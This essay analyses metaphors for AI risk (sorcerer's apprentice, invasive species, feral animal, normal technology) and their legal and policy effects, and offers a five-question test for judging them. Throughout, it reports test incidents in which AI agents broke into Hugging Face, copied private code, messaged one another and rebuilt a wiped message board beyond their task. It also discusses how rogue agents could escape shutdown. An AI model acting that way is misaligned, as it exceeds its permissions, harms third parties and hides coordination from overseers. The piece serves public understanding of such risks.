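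Maas argues that comparisons influence what people invent, what scholars study, which problems politicians take up, which solutions they consider, and how courts apply the law. The phrase "computer on wheels", for instance, reportedly helped keep engineers and investors interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled an early model.

Court rulings on search engines show how a comparison can become a rule. In 1974 the U.S. Supreme Court held that Florida could not make a newspaper print a politician's reply to its criticism, because editors have the right to choose what to print. American courts in the mid-2000s tended to treat search engines the same way. In *Langdon v. Google* (2007), a man asked a federal court to make search companies carry advertisements for his political websites. The court refused, partly because it considered this similar to forcing a newspaper to publish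 something.

The comparison is fair in one respect, since both businesses select what people see. But it hides that an editor reads the articles she rejects, while a search program ranks billions of pages that nobody at the company has read.

Judges may soon face a similar choice about chatbots. Section 230, an American law, protects online services from liability for what their users post. A company may share some of that protection if a judge decides that its chatbot is like a search engine, but it may have to pay for the chatbot's false statements if the judge decides that the chatbot is more like an author. Whether AI companies pay for harm, as Vivek Wadhwa demands, could depend more on this decision than on any comparison with *Jurassic Park*.

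Comparisons have a limited effect on opinion, though. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime described as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher policing, while those who read "virus" put more weight on measures like those used in public health. But most people in both groups preferred law and order.

A comparison can be factually wrong, although Maas thinks comparisons are really only more or less suitable for a purpose. Artists who sued the makers of image generators described the programs as collage tools that store compressed copies of the artists' pictures. Whether the programs store copies is a question of fact, and the artists' opponents say they don't.

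### Four rivals

Speakers who find *Frankenstein* and *Jurassic Park* misleading have several alternatives.

| Comparison | Motive | Copies | Who is responsible | Remedy it suggests | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorcerer's apprentice | None, since the broom obeys an order | Several, all alike | The apprentice | A word that stops it | The agents knew they were breaking a rule |
| Invasive species | None, though it spreads as if it had one | Many, and increasing | Whoever let it in | Inspection and early removal | Companies own and copy the models |
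| Feral animal | None in particular | Many | The former keeper | Small steps that people can reverse | Some systems were never tame |
| Normal technology | Only the motives of people | As many as people use | Whoever deploys it | Defences around the system | Harm can come before deployment |

In August 2026, the South African Sunday Times' *The AI Pandora's Box is open* likened the break-outs to the Mickey Mouse version of the sorcerer's apprentice, Norbert Wiener's favourite comparison. A detail in Goethe's poem fits the break-outs very well. When the boy splits the broom with an axe to stop it, both halves get up and fetch water. Similarly, when OpenAI wiped its agents' message board, they built another.

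But nobody in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" tells the broom not to flood the house, whereas OpenAI's test instructions told the agents which method to use. The poem also ends with the return of a master who knows the right words, while OpenAI's experts were there all along.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, suggested invasive species as a comparison in 2023. Fox News' *AI could go 'Terminator,' gain upper hand over humans* described his reasoning. Suppose one company tells its AI to plan a marketing campaign without breaking the law, and another tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The second system has more options, so it will tend to do better, and more companies will want one like it. This can happen even if no system wants anything and people do all the copying, so the objection that language models do not breed does not defeat his argument.

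After the attack on Hugging Face, Perrigo (2026) recommended comparing rogue AI to an invasive species in his *TIME* article *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*. The Russian-language Latvian news site bb.lv, in *Страшнее Терминатора. Учёные предупредили о новой угрозе ИИ* (2026), reported on a scientific paper that distinguishes farmers from pest controllers. Farmers get more milk by choosing which cows breed, whereas people who poison cockroaches leave the resistant ones to breed and end up with cockroaches that the poison doesn't kill. According to the paper, AI developers are still in the farmer's position, and the danger would come from losing control of how AI systems are copied. A system wouldn't have to be clever to do harm in that case, just as the rabies virus changes a dog's behaviour without being able to think.

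The comparison suits stolen or published models better than it suits the July agents, which ran on OpenAI's own servers. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph, an AI scientist at Harvard, explains that shutting down a rogue agent would require tracing the harm to it, finding the computers it was running on, and having the power to switch them off. Those computers might be in another country or belong to people who don't know the agent is there.

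People usually try to remove an invasive species, but Joseph compares independent agents to animals that people might domesticate. He would consider giving them legal rights in exchange for obligations, as the law does with companies. So even people who agree that AI is like a new species can disagree about what to do with it. Joseph also warns that the comparison to animals makes people picture a single violent act, when the harm might build up slowly from many agents that are each fairly harmless.

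Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez, in *Is AI becoming feral?*, suggest the related word "feral" for something that was once tame and slipped out of control, like the imported goats that stripped islands of their vegetation. They advise institutions to take weak signals seriously, invite critics in, and prefer measures that they can monitor and reverse. They also warn that a hurried patch may only move the behaviour somewhere less visible, which is roughly what happened with the second message board.

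However, the research model behind most of the July activity was still in training, so it had never been tame in the way a goat is. The writers stretch the word further when they apply it to the printing press. Printing upset the Church because people such as Martin Luther used it deliberately, so the technology was hardly running wild.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want to stop comparing AI to creatures. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, and treat it as a tool that people can keep under control. They expect its effects to be large but to take decades, because organisations change slowly. In their view, most of the danger comes from how people deploy AI, so the best protections are outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender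 is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can catch the fraud. The comparison with ordinary technology fits scams and impersonation, the largest group in Atherton's list of incidents, much better than comparisons with monsters do.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. They imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and so ignores traffic laws. They argue that its owners would shut it down at once, so it would never reach a position of power.

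The attack on Hugging Face counts against this view, because the agents did their damage during a test, before OpenAI had released the main model to anyone. But Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that Hugging Face's own staff locked the agents out a week before OpenAI knew what had happened. That supports their case for defences around the system, though the agents had already copied private code.

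Some critics object to the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike earlier ones. Another post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, argues that the word doesn't suit systems that might eventually replace people in much of their work. The two computer scientists partly concede the point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and that in an ideal world "AI as Technology" would have been a better title.

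### A working test

Maas suggests judging a comparison by asking what it emphasises, what it hides, what else the speaker could have chosen, and which rules it favours. A newspaper reader can do something similar with five questions.

1. What does the comparison suggest the system was trying to do, and is there evidence for that?
2. How many copies were there, and where were they running?
3. Who could have prevented the harm, and does the comparison mention them?
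4. What remedy does it suggest, and would that have worked?
5. Would the point survive a different comparison, or none?

The Sunday Times column has a good sentence to try them on: "OpenAI and Anthropic recently admitted that the mops and buckets got away from them."

Mops want nothing, so comparing the agents to them rightly implies that the agents had no grievance. But the comparison hides the fact that many of OpenAI's agents noted that the attack was outside their task. The plural is also right. "Got away" is less accurate, because OpenAI's models never left its servers. The suggested remedy is a magic word, but OpenAI already had a working off switch and didn't know it needed to use it. The column could have made its main point without any comparison, by reporting that the companies' agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

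The sentence is weakest on responsibility. It names both companies but compares them to Mickey Mouse, an untrained boy who had no warning. Anthropic had set up its tests wrongly, and in May some OpenAI staff had noticed agents leaving messages for one another. The columnist could have kept the joke and still been accurate by adding that somebody at OpenAI had seen the puddles six weeks earlier.
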